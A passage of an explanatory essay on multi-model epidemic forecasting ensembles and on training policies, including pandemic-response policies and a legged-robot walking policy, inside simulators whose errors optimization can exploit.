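The ensemble did much worse when the epidemic changed direction. Like most of the models, it predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In terms of the formula, ρ was high when officials most needed a warning. The models were similar in that 24 of the 28 used reported cases as an input, and only seven explicitly assumed that distancing or other behavior would change during the forecast period.

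Forecasts of cases should give an earlier warning than forecasts of deaths, but they were less reliable. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 95% intervals contained the outcome less than half the time during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's intervals for the following week contained the outcome less than half the time. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, reported cases fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places at every forecast horizon.

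A European hub covering 32 countries had similar results. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the hub's ensemble outperformed 83% of the individual models' forecasts for cases and 91% of those for deaths. This ensemble, too, performed poorly at turning points.

The European hub's accuracy also depended heavily on how it combined the models. It first took the mean of the forecasts, but switched to the median in July 2021 because a few extreme forecasts were distorting the result. If five models predict 90, 95, 100, 105 and 5,000 deaths, for example, the mean is 1,078 and the median is 100. When Sherratt and colleagues compared the two methods over the whole year, the mean scored 1.81 for deaths one week ahead, much worse than the naive forecast, and the median scored 0.61. But the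 median will also be wrong when most of the models are wrong in the same direction.

Recent evaluations suggest that a hub needs several models but not dozens. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) built ensembles of every possible size from the European forecasts for five countries. Accuracy usually improved most as ensembles grew from two to four models, then leveled off or improved slowly. The formula produces the same pattern when errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, four models give about 70% of the improvement that an unlimited number would.

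Becker and colleagues found no clear benefit from mixing different types of model. This is surprising if one expects statistical and mechanistic models to make different mistakes. They had few single-type ensembles to compare, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Models of different types may also make similar mistakes because they use the same data.

It is also hard to pick the best models in advance. Becker and colleagues found no consistent benefit from keeping only the models that had done well in the previous four weeks. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) weighted models by their recent accuracy in three seasons of US influenza forecasts. At least one weighted ensemble beat the plain median each season, but it was not the same one every time. For national hospital admissions, a mean weighted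 by accuracy over the previous two weeks had 20% less error than the plain median in 2024–25, but more than twice as much in 2022–23. Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the plain median for now.

Australia combined forecasts from only three or four teams at a time. The teams met every week to review each other's forecasts and left out any that differed dramatically from what the group expected. The review catches technical mistakes, but it could also remove the only model that had correctly detected a change in the epidemic's direction. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, evaluated about 100,000 of the resulting predictions. The ensemble consistently outperformed its members, but it too did worst when the epidemic was changing quickly.

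Hubs are now routine for other respiratory diseases. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that the CDC's influenza ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, while no single type of model was consistently best. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* reports that the health security agency's combined forecasts for that winter were well calibrated and often did about as well as the best combination chosen in hindsight. However, *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* describes a comparison for West Nile virus in which the historical average number of cases beat most of the models and their ensemble.

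### Scenarios months ahead

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub gave teams the harder task of projecting several months ahead under stated assumptions. Four to nine teams took part in each round. Their projections could fail either because the assumptions turned out wrong or because the models were wrong even when the assumptions held.

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* examines these failures separately for 14 published rounds. Most rounds varied two assumptions, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a new variant, and gave each a low and a high value. The researchers could check 19 of these pairs of values, and in 14 the real value fell between the two for most of the projection period. They had no suitable data to check assumptions about the strength of government restrictions. Unanticipated variants made the scenarios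 out of date in seven of the 14 rounds, after 22 weeks on average, though half of these variants arrived within about 16 weeks.

In the weeks when the assumptions were close to reality, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for a typical member. Part of this improvement comes from how the hub combines predictions. Suppose one model projects 100 deaths, give or take 10, and another projects 300, give or take 10. Averaging the two ranges gives 200, give or take 10, a confident prediction that neither model supports. The hub averages the probabilities instead, so its combined projection puts half the weight near 100 and half near 300. Averaging probabilities keeps the disagreement visible, but it can't add a possibility that no model considered.

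The ensemble clearly beat a naive projection of no change, but it was poor at predicting changes. It correctly identified 43% of the time whether cases, hospital admissions and deaths would rise, fall or stay flat, compared with 33% for random guessing. It identified only 24% of increases.

The Delta wave shows that this can happen even when the range for one assumption includes the true value, because other assumptions can still be wrong. In two rounds, the variant's true transmissibility fell between the low and high values, yet the ensemble missed the wave's timing and size. The researchers think vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast, Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and people changed their behavior during a quiet early summer.

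*Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support* describes a newer method that selects individual simulated epidemics as data arrive, discarding projections as they go wrong, and tests it on US influenza projections for two winters. The method could save modelers from starting again every few weeks, but it can only select from epidemics that the models have already produced.

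None of these scores measures how well the hub estimated the effect of a policy. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) explains why a model can match reality closely and still get that effect wrong. Suppose a hub asks for the number of infections if 70% or 80% of people get vaccinated, and 75% actually do. One model projects 100,000 infections at the lower level and 60,000 at the higher, while another projects 85,000 and 75,000. Halfway between, both give 80,000. If 80,000 people are infected, both models appear to match exactly, but one estimates that raising vaccination from 70% to 80% prevents 40,000 infections and the other only 10,000. A government deciding whether to pay for a vaccination campaign needs to know which estimate is right.

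### Testing every policy in every model

When choosing a policy, it helps to compare the options within each model before combining the results. Suppose one model projects 10,000 infections if workplaces open and 5,000 if they stay closed, while another projects 60,000 and 30,000. Pooling the results gives a range of 10,000 to 60,000 for opening and 5,000 to 30,000 for staying closed. These ranges overlap, which makes the choice look uncertain, even though keeping workplaces closed halves infections in both models.

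*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 trial of a procedure for comparing policies across several models. Sixteen groups, with 17 models between them, considered a typical US county of 100,000 people that had closed its nonessential workplaces. The county could keep them closed for six months, reopen them once daily cases fell to 5% of their peak, reopen them two weeks after the peak, or reopen them immediately. For each option, the groups projected infections, deaths, peak hospital demand, the chance of a new outbreak and the number of days closed.

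Each group first worked alone. The organizers then shared all the results without names, so that nobody would defer to a prominent team, and an independent facilitator led a discussion. Afterward the groups ran their models again. The organizers wanted to clear up misunderstandings without pushing anyone toward a consensus on the science.

The discussion turned up several misunderstandings, and averaging the first-round results would have combined answers to different questions. Groups had counted the days of closure from different dates, so their answers varied even for the option of staying closed throughout. In the second round, all of them answered 184 days for that option. Another option was originally to reopen when cases fell to 1% of the peak, but in several models cases never fell that far, so the option was the same as staying closed. The organizers changed the threshold to 5% and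 gave everyone a definition of "peak" that a local official could calculate from reported cases.

The final projections, with each group weighted equally, were:

| When workplaces reopen | Median infections | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Not within six months | 8,500 | 184 |
| Cases at 5% of peak | about 16,400 | 129 |
| Two weeks after peak | about 26,000 | 96 |
| At once | 48,100 | 0 |

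The individual models mostly ranked the options in this order, though they projected very different numbers of infections. Shea and colleagues hadn't expected this agreement, given how little anyone knew about the measures' effects. But the options differ mainly in how long workplaces stay closed, and in almost any transmission model, more contact at work means more infections. Agreement would be stronger evidence in a case like Cornell's, where the ranking depended on how students would respond to each option.

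The exercise did not identify a best policy either, because the fewer days of closure a policy required, the more infections it led to. Shea and colleagues had hoped that reopening once cases fell to 5% of the peak would be nearly as safe as staying closed, but it led to almost twice as many infections. Someone still had to decide how many more infections to accept in exchange for 55 fewer days of closure.

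Keeping the full range of results was useful for planning because the medians alone would have hidden a difference in risk. The median peak in hospital demand was similar whether workplaces stayed closed or reopened two weeks after the peak. But the chance of needing more than the county's 200 beds was 11% if they stayed closed and 34% if they reopened.

The researchers later compared the projections with deaths in 84 counties of similar size that had kept at least partial stay-at-home orders. The median was 48 deaths, compared with a projected 73, and most counties fell well within the projected range. Like the replays of England's epidemic, this comparison tests only one policy.

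The procedure was also slow. The final results came in mid-July, two months after the reopening date the groups had modeled. Shea and colleagues suggest using first-round results for urgent decisions, and note that the Scenario Modeling Hub later produced emergency Omicron projections only about two weeks apart.

### Training a policy against many simulators

Engineers who train AI agents can also either average an agent's performance over several simulators or test it in each one separately. In domain randomization, the training program randomly changes the simulator's settings between practice runs so that the policy learns to do well on average. The program might vary the weight of a robot's arm or the friction in its joints.

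Randomizing among simulators during training protects against errors that occur in only some of them. Suppose a glitch in one of 20 simulators awards 100 points for a maneuver that loses 10 points in the other 19. A program trained only in the faulty simulator would learn the maneuver. A program trained in all 20 would learn to avoid it, because it loses an average of 4.5 points. Randomization makes no difference if all 20 simulators have the glitch, and it cannot supply a missing mechanism, such as households in the SIR model.

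A policy that does well on average may still do terribly in a few simulators. An alternative is to choose the policy whose worst result is best:

maximize over policies [ the minimum over simulators of the policy's score ]

*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that improves a policy while searching for the simulator settings where it performs worst. If the search stops at settings that are bad but not the worst, the policy becomes robust to them and stays weak elsewhere. The method therefore tracks several candidates for the worst settings and replaces any that are too similar or rarely turn out to be the worst. On 19 simulated control tasks, its worst-case performance was generally better than that of the comparison methods.

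A small example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The table gives the total harm from illness and restrictions under three epidemic policies in three models, so lower numbers are better. For each policy, the last column gives the largest amount by which its total exceeds the lowest total in the same model.

| Policy | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Worst cost | Largest shortfall |
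|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 20 | 75 | 35 | 75 | 25 |
| Medium | 25 | 35 | 55 | 38 | 55 | 15 |
| Strict | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

Averaging favors the light policy, and worst-case optimization favors the strict one. If model A is right, choosing the strict policy over the light one raises the cost from 10 to 50. Tanabe and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case methods are often too conservative, and mention methods that minimize the largest shortfall instead. In this example, those methods select the medium policy. Barnett and colleagues' robust planner is another compromise, since it gives bad cases extra weight without considering only the worst one.

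Worst-case optimization also depends heavily on which models are in the set. Suppose we add a fourth model in which restrictions do lasting economic damage, and the light, medium and strict policies cost 60, 80 and 120. Their worst costs across all four models are now 75, 80 and 120, so the rule switches from the strictest policy to the lightest. Adding a model can never lower the worst-case cost of the policy the rule selects. An engineer who includes every conceivable simulator to be safe may end up with a policy designed around the least plausible one.

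Leaving a model out is also risky. Tanabe and colleagues assume that the real environment matches one of the simulator's possible settings, and their guarantee fails if it doesn't. Their example is mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly because of manufacturing errors. An engineer can measure a batch and set sensible limits. Dann and colleagues point out that when a program learns its simulator from data, nobody has such limits in advance.

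Learned simulators allow another kind of caution. The engineer trains several neural networks on the same records and reduces the agent's reward wherever their predictions differ:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement between the networks

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The networks' predictions tend to agree in situations that are common in the records and differ in rare ones, so the penalty discourages the agent from exploiting unreliable predictions about unfamiliar situations. Dann and colleagues describe a closely related approach that penalizes actions that depart from the known data. Either penalty may lead the agent to reject an unfamiliar policy that would have worked well, which in an epidemic would favor the policies governments used last time.

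Neither the penalty nor the worst-case rule helps with an error that all the models share. Suppose the three models in the table leave out lasting economic damage, and the fourth model is accurate. The strict policy costs 50 in all three, so it gets no penalty for disagreement. If the penalty is half the gap between a policy's highest and lowest costs, the light policy's average rises to 67.5 and the medium policy's to about 53, which leaves the strict policy with the lowest. The strict policy also wins under the worst-case rule, because its cost is never above 50 in the three models, but its real cost is 120, the highest of the three policies.

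A search that avoids disagreement between models moves toward policies where the models agree, including policies they all get wrong. Networks trained on the same records are especially likely to make the same mistakes. If every lockdown in the records came when people were already frightened, all the networks may attribute the effects of fear to lockdowns, and training ten more networks on those records won't correct this.

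New observations can correct it if they come from the right situations. Dann and colleagues' method searches for policies whose simulated and real results differ most, then collects more data in the situations those policies lead to. They tested it on simulated control tasks, where trying out a bad policy harms nobody. The method reduced prediction error in the situations that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained entirely in the improved simulators performed close to the best possible in the true environment.

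## Pandemic policies trained by machine learning inside simulators

A government can't try out bad policies to improve a simulator, as Dann and colleagues could in their control tasks. Most researchers who use machine learning to design pandemic policies therefore train and judge the policies in the same simulator. The best-known public trial of this approach is the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, which grew out of a system that researchers at the technology company Cognizant built in spring 2020.

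### Predicting cases, then prescribing measures

*From Prediction to Prescription* (Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of two neural networks, a predictor and a prescriptor. The predictor forecasts a country's COVID-19 cases from its recent case numbers and the measures in force. The prescriptor chooses the measures, and a search program looks for prescriptors that do well according to the predictor. The predictor is a simulator learned from data, with very little epidemiology written in by hand.

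Each day it predicts a growth factor, which is the seven-day average of new cases divided by the same average a day earlier, adjusted for people who have already had a recorded infection. The paper writes this factor as R, but it isn't the reproduction number. The prediction is

R̂ = (1 − g)h

The term h is how fast cases would grow without measures, and g, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the measures suppress that growth. One part of the network estimates h from the growth factors of the past 21 days. Another part estimates g from the strictness, over the same 21 days, of eight kinds of measure, such as school closures and travel bans. If h is 1.10 and g is 0.15, then R̂ is 0.935 and cases shrink by 6.5% a day.

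Miikkulainen and colleagues constrained the network so that making any measure stricter can never lower g, and so can never raise the predicted growth factor. They enforced this by replacing every negative weight in the part of the network that computes g with its absolute value after each training step.

They present the constraint as a way to get sensible predictions from limited data. It probably also prevents an error that the search would otherwise have exploited, though this is an inference and they don't report it. Governments tighten rules when cases rise, so strict rules and fast growth often appear together in the records. An unconstrained network could learn from this that strict rules cause growth. A search program would then find that lifting every restriction reduces both predicted cases and costs, and would recommend doing so.

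The constraint fixes only the direction of the effect, so the network can still get the size wrong, for instance by attributing the effects of people's own caution to official measures. It guarantees that direction only for the next day's prediction, because nothing constrains how h responds to lower growth on later days. The constraint is also sometimes false, and this predictor could not represent a case like Cornell's, where modelers expected an online semester to cause more infections than an in-person one.

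The program forecasts further ahead by using each day's prediction as an input for the next day. Miikkulainen and colleagues compared their network with standard methods on the 20 countries with the most cases, using two weeks of data from May 2020 that none of the methods had been trained on.

| Method | Average error in next day's growth factor | Average error in 14-day case total |
|---|---|---|
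| Standard neural network | 0.77 | 247% |
| Random forest | 0.51 | 95% |
| Support vector regression | 0.52 | 71% |
| Linear model | 0.90 | 64% |
| Their network | 0.51 | 42% |

Random forests and support vector regression, two common ways of fitting complicated curves, predicted much better than the linear model one day ahead but worse than it over two weeks. A method that predicts well from real data can still predict badly from its own slightly wrong predictions. Small errors also compound, so if the growth factor is 1% too high every day, predicted daily cases are 15% too high after 14 days and six times the true number after 180.

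The second figure matters because the search scored prescriptors over 180 days. It began with 250 small networks with random weights. Each one read the last 21 days of growth factors and set a level for each of the eight measures, and the predictor estimated the results in 20 countries. The program kept the best networks, mixed and slightly altered their weights to make new ones, and repeated this for 110 generations, which took about three days on one computer. Because it had two objectives, fewer cases and less strict measures, it produced a range of prescriptors from which a government would choose, from near-total lockdown to no restrictions.

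In the middle of that range, the prescriptors usually kept schools and workplaces restricted and lifted most other measures. Miikkulainen and colleagues conclude that long indoor contact matters more than brief encounters. That is plausible, but the result also depends on how they measure cost. They add up the strictness levels in an Oxford University database, where limiting gatherings to ten people counts as 4 points and closing all but essential workplaces counts as 3. Few economists would agree that the limit on gatherings costs more. The separate effects of the measures are also hard to estimate from such data, as the dispute over Flaxman and colleagues' study showed.

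Some prescriptors opened and closed workplaces in alternate weeks. *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, 2020) presents this as a creative discovery. It could be one, since other researchers had proposed similar schedules. But the predictor uses the past 21 days of measures as input, so it may keep predicting lower transmission from last week's closure after workplaces reopen. Alternating weeks would then get most of the predicted benefit of continuous closure with workplaces closed half the time, whether or not transmission actually stayed low. The predictor's accuracy can't settle this, because its training data probably included few or no countries that alternated closures every week.

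In one comparison with real events, the researchers ran the predictor from 16 March 2020 with Italy in full lockdown, and it forecast far fewer cases than Italy had. They suggest that Italians were not yet following the rules closely, or that the population was older and more susceptible than elsewhere. They also found that the predictor was least certain about light restrictions, because few countries had reopened yet. They call the system a proof of concept.

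The method is supposed to be a loop in which someone applies the best prescriptor in the real world and adds the results to the training data, but that step was missing for the pandemic. Miikkulainen describes another project that included it, in which researchers grew basil under a few hundred combinations of light settings, trained a predictor of flavor on the results, and used it to search about a million recipes. The recipes with the best predicted flavor kept the lights on 24 hours a day, which surprised the biologists, but they could test the prediction by growing the basil.

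### What the XPRIZE challenge could test

The XPRIZE Foundation and Cognizant offered $500,000 in prizes for better predictors and prescriptors. According to Cognizant's *The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge*, the prediction phase ran from November 2020 to January 2021, and the prescription phase ran in January and February 2021.

The prediction phase tested forecasts against real outcomes. According to XPRIZE's *Challenge Guidelines* (2020), teams had to submit their final predictors by 22 December, and the organizers compared the forecasts with the cases that countries reported afterward, so nobody could have fitted a model to those cases in advance. But like a test on past data, it covered only the measures that governments actually took.

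The second phase dealt only with the alternatives. No government was going to carry out the teams' plans, so the organizers ran each prescriptor for up to 90 simulated days against a standard predictor. A prescriptor scored a point for every rival it beat on both cases and strictness. Teams could use the standard predictor during development, so they could optimize against the same program used to score them.

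The guidelines told teams to avoid "shortcuts" and "loopholes" that raised their scores at the expense of real-world performance. Such a rule can deter deliberate cheating, but it does much less to prevent a search from exploiting an error that nobody on the team has noticed. The judges also had no real outcomes that would have exposed such an error.

*Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19*, by Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues, describes the winning entry from their team, ValenciaIA4COVID. Their predictor had about 20% less error than the organizers' baseline over three weeks and 14% less over 180 days. Valencia's regional government used the team's forecasts during the wave of infections after Christmas 2020, and the team reports that they were very accurate.

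Building the prescriptor was harder, because the challenge's 12 measures and their levels allow 7,776,000 combinations. The team noticed that if it held any given combination fixed for about 21 days, the predicted growth factor settled at a value that depended on the combination but not the country. It could therefore measure that value once for each of tens of thousands of combinations, store the results in a table, and look up the best trade-offs for any country.

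Lozano and colleagues call this regularity a principle and hope to prove it. For a predictor of this form, most of the proof is already in the formula. After 21 days of unchanged measures, g is constant and h depends only on the predictor's own earlier outputs. If those outputs settle at some value R*, it must satisfy

R* = (1 − g) × h(R*, R*, …, R*)

No term in this equation refers to a country, so unless it has several solutions, the predictor must eventually give Italy and Vietnam the same growth factor under the same rules. Real countries need not behave this way. The Italian lockdown is evidence that they don't, since Miikkulainen and colleagues attributed its poor results to differences between Italy and other countries.

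The winning prescriptor thus relies on a property of the simulator. Its advice may still be good, because the ranking of measures might be similar in most countries, but the challenge had no way to check this. Lozano and colleagues say they could not evaluate the prescriptor against ground truth, so they compared it with two simpler methods. In 31-day simulations, its plans beat the other methods' plans on both objectives 927 times and lost 47 times. One of the simpler methods, which switches on the measures with the most predicted effect for their cost, won 921 times and lost 114.

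Using one predictor for everybody was fair to the teams, but any error in that predictor could reverse the ranking of two prescriptors. The organizers could have learned more by scoring the final entries in several predictors that the teams had never had access to, and the first phase had produced dozens of candidate predictors. This would have caught plans that depended on the quirks of one network, though not errors common to all the predictors.

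### Later systems and their simulators

Other groups kept the same basic plan but built different simulators. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) presents an agent-based simulator from Sony's AI division. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) uses a compartmental model with random fluctuations to imitate whole countries. *Neetyabhas* (Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues, 2026) allows for officials with inaccurate data and people who don't follow the rules.

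| Study | Training simulator | What the policy minimizes | Tests beyond the training setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kompella and colleagues | Town of 1,000 individuals | Hospital overload, strictness, frequent rule changes | A town of 10,000 in the same simulator |
| *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* | Five-compartment model scaled to the UK | Infections, deaths, economic cost | Other diseases and contact rates in the same simulator |
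| Venugopalan and colleagues | Community of 1,000 individuals | Infections, hospital patients, households short of supplies | Extra noise in the same simulator |

None of the three tested its policies in a simulator that somebody else had built, let alone in a real outbreak.

In Sony's simulator, people go to work, school, shops and hair salons hour by hour, and the government sees only imperfect test results and hospital numbers. The learned policy chooses each day whether to tighten or loosen restrictions on a five-stage scale. It did better than every hand-written policy the researchers tried, including rough copies of what Sweden and Italy did early in the pandemic.

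The evidence that this town resembles a real one is thin. Kompella and colleagues took many settings from earlier studies, then adjusted one number, the average rate at which people spread the virus, until deaths peaked after about 30 days, as they had in Sweden. They searched between 0.01 and 0.03 and settled on 0.03, the top of the range, so a higher value might have fitted better. Matching the date of one peak is also weak evidence that closing schools has the right effect in the simulator. The researchers say they mainly meant to show that the simulator can be calibrated, and that anyone using it for real decisions would have to fit it to the community in question.

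The policy also depends on reward weights that its developers describe as arbitrary. A day at the strictest stage carries the same penalty as having 25% more critically ill patients than hospital beds. The policy does react to hospital data, and such feedback can make up for some errors in a simulator. But the test in a larger simulated town gives little evidence of how many, because infection followed the same rules there.

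The 2025 study makes the stronger claim that its simulator reproduces national epidemics with "orders of magnitude higher fidelity" than the two types of model that earlier studies used. It measures error as the gap between the simulated and real infection totals, divided by the real total. Across six countries, the new simulator's error ranged from 0.29 for the UK to 0.91 for the United States, while the older types' errors ranged from about 155 to 5,500.

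A simulator that predicted no infections would score 1 on this measure, which is close to the new simulator's result for the United States and far better than the results of both older types. So the comparison mostly shows that the older models, as set up for this test, were useless at national scale. The new simulator is better, but it can still be wrong by most of the total, and the measure doesn't account for when the infections happened.

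The study does not model people who break the rules. It argues that calibration can account for this omission as long as compliance has no strong pattern over time. But in many places compliance did have a strong pattern, because it fell as people grew tired of restrictions or rose as mounting deaths frightened them.

Its policies have a flaw that can be detected without real data. Its formula for economic cost includes closures and quarantines but treats vaccination as free. When the researchers told the agent to put the economy first, it used no measures at all, and infections rose sharply. Vaccinating as fast as possible would have prevented some of those infections and deaths at no economic cost under this formula. The learned policy therefore wasn't the best available even inside the simulator, so a poor policy can result from a weak search as well as from a bad model.

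Venugopalan and colleagues deal with two of the omissions directly. Their government sets the start and end dates of lockdowns and vaccination campaigns. During training, an opponent interferes with each decision:

action carried out = (1 − α) × government's choice + α × opponent's choice

The opponent represents people who ignore instructions. If the government wants a lockdown to start on day 20, the opponent prefers day 60 and α is 0.1, the lockdown starts on day 24. To account for inaccurate data, the program keeps a range of estimates of how good each action is, instead of a single number.

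With little noise in the simulation, standard reinforcement learning did about as well as the new methods. With more noise, the new methods kept the peaks lower and the results more consistent. These results are useful evidence about noise, but they have the same limit as domain randomization, which prepares a policy only for the variations that someone thought to include. The simulated people choose whether to wear masks, get vaccinated and go shopping according to points that the researchers assigned, such as a penalty of 4 for wearing one type of mask and a reward of 10 for staying uninfected. If real people weigh these things differently, adding noise to the case counts won't reveal the difference.

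*Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for epidemic control, drawn from a search up to July 2025. The programs in these papers allocate vaccines and ventilators, restrict travel, or combine several measures, and nearly all of them learn in a simulator that the researchers built or adapted. Their objectives also vary. One study of lockdowns in 100 regions gives a day of lockdown in one region the same weight as one infection, and each death 2.5 times as much. Liu and colleagues warn that such weighted sums can hide good compromises if the weights are badly chosen.

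They recommend common benchmarks so that researchers can compare methods. This is sensible, since policies from different simulators are nearly impossible to compare. But a common benchmark would have the same weakness as XPRIZE's standard predictor if everyone optimized against it. Their list of future directions doesn't include the tests in live outbreaks that Bolshov and Chumachenko call for.

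### A language model as the epidemic simulator

Memon and colleagues replaced the epidemic equations with a language model. They further trained Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, on weekly data from the 50 US states between January 2021 and late 2022. Given a description of a state's situation and a proposed set of measures, the model predicts which of five categories next week's trend in hospital admissions will fall into. Repeating this week after week gives a simulated epidemic.

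Two other language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-7B, proposed the measures. Each simulation started on 5 September 2022 and ran for six weeks. The researchers also improved Qwen's proposals by rewriting its instructions based on the simulated results and by using reinforcement learning.

| Source of the measures | Match with the real measures | Fall in hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 30.3% | 39.1% (simulated) |
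| Qwen-7B with reinforcement learning | 42.2% | 46.1% (simulated) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.8% | 46.5% (simulated) |
| Qwen-7B with rewritten instructions | 49.5% | 48.7% (simulated) |
| State governments | 100% | 37.1% (observed) |

Memon and colleagues point out that both untuned models exceeded the reduction observed under the real measures, and the best policy beat it by 11.6 percentage points. But the last row comes from the world and the others come from the simulator. A fair comparison would run the real measures through the simulator too. If S is the fall it would have predicted for them, then

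48.7 − 37.1 = (48.7 − S) + (S − 37.1)

The first bracket is the new policy's advantage inside the simulator. The second is the simulator's error in predicting what really happened. Memon and colleagues don't report S, so the 11.6 points could be all advantage, all error or a mixture of the two. If the simulator would have predicted a 50% fall under the real measures, the new policy is slightly worse than what the states did.

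The table gives some reason to suspect error. All four sets of proposals did better in the simulator than the real outcomes, even those of the untuned Qwen, which matched the real measures less than a third of the time. The simulated results also improve steadily as the proposals come closer to the real measures. If that pattern continued, the real measures would do best in the simulator, and S would be above 48.7. Four points are too few to rely on, but they are at least as consistent with an optimistic simulator as with language models having found better policies than 50 state governments.

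A small weekly error is enough to produce the difference between a 37.1% fall and a 48.7% fall over six weeks, which are falls of about 7.4% and 10.5% a week. A simulator limited to five trend categories could easily be wrong by three percentage points a week, and the mistakes add up when each prediction feeds into the next.

The results for Qwen before and after tuning are easier to interpret, because both come from the simulator. Rewriting the instructions produced proposals that score higher in the simulator. That could reflect better epidemic control, or the tuning could have found measures whose benefits the simulator overestimates. Miikkulainen and colleagues' predictor has a rule that stricter measures can't increase transmission. This setup, as described, has no similar rule, so the language model may have learned from its data that some restrictions increase hospitalizations.

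Memon and colleagues describe their studies as minimal and call for better ways to check whether such simulators are right about actions that nobody took. A simple first step would be to run the historical measures in the simulator. If the simulated fall were near 37%, that would rule out a general bias toward optimism, though the simulator could still be wrong about the new measures.

### Testing travelers at the Greek border

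In 2020, Greece used reinforcement learning without simulating the epidemic. It had far more arriving travelers than it could test, so Bastani and colleagues built a system called Eva to choose whom to test at 40 entry points. Liu and colleagues report that 400 health workers and 32 laboratories supported the work. Of the systems in the 19 papers they cover, Eva is the only one they describe as deployed.

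Eva sorted travelers into types using demographic information and treated the choice of which types to test as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the best machine but can identify it only by playing the others too. Here each type of traveler is a machine, each test is a play, and finding an infected person without symptoms is a win.

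Suppose officials have 1,000 tests a day for two equally large types of traveler, with infection rates of 0.2% and 1%. Testing at random finds about 6 infected people a day. Testing only the second type finds 10, but officials then learn nothing more about the first. If they keep 100 tests for the first type, they find about 9 in total and have a good chance of noticing if that type's infection rate jumps to 3%. Those 100 tests would then find about three infected people a day instead of one every five days.

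The tests held back for exploration also let officials check the system against random testing. They show how common infection is in groups the system would otherwise ignore, so officials can use real results, rather than a simulated epidemic, to estimate how many infections random testing would have found.

Eva could use real feedback because it chose which of thousands of travelers to test, and each test returned a result for one person. A poor choice wasted a swab or missed a case. A government choosing lockdowns makes perhaps 30 decisions a year, waits weeks to see the effect of each, and never sees what the other choice would have done. Laboratory results also measured Eva's objective directly, whereas the XPRIZE prescriptors needed a predictor to estimate how many cases they had prevented.

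That objective is narrower than Greece's goal of reducing infections inside the country. An infected traveler whom Eva caught might otherwise have infected nobody or started an outbreak on an island. Officials would still need an epidemic model to estimate how many infections Eva prevented by catching infected travelers at the border.

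## What this implies for training AI agents in simulated environments

Greek officials got a real laboratory result for every traveler they chose to test. Developers of AI agents can collect real results too, but an agent that learns by trial and error needs far more attempts than real robots could withstand or customers would tolerate. Agents therefore do much of their practice in simulation. In 2026 developers rely on four main kinds of simulated environment, and each tends to leave out something different.

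| Environment | What produces the next situation | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | Equations for bodies, joints and contact | How a real motor responds |
| Learned world model | A neural network trained on recordings | Events absent from the recordings |
| Software sandbox | Real programs on an isolated computer | Other people who depend on the same files |
| Simulated user | A language model playing a customer | Impatience, vague requests, complaints |

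These gaps can do the same damage as leaving households or people's caution out of an epidemic model. Training favors whatever actions score well, so if an action's only drawback lies in the part the simulator leaves out, training won't penalize it. The sandbox is a partial exception, because its programs really run. Its weak point is often the score, since another program usually has to check whether the agent did the job.

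### A recording without falls

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a published world model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model uses the robot's last 32 body readings and joint commands to predict the reading one fiftieth of a second later. Feeding each prediction back into the model produces simulated motion that a reinforcement learning program can use for practice.

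The model's developers released one recording, 200 seconds of walking in which the robot never falls. Singh trained new copies of the model on this recording, then trained walking policies inside them using the developers' settings of 4,096 imagined robots, 100 steps at a time, for 500 rounds. Each policy trained for about 205 million steps, or 47 days of imagined walking, in a model that had learned from just over three minutes of data.

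In three of these rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2% of imagined episodes ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same policies in a physics engine, they fell in all 80 episodes. A policy trained in the developers' released model fell in only 10% of episodes, although its imagined score was lower (2.07, compared with 3.79 to 5.13 for the others). The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the released model subtracts a penalty for uncertain predictions and the rebuilt ones don't. But choosing the policy with the highest imagined score would have meant choosing one that fell in every physics-engine episode.

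The rebuilt simulators were accurate on parts of the recording that Singh had held back, but those parts, like the rest, showed a robot trotting normally. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the developers' own policy.

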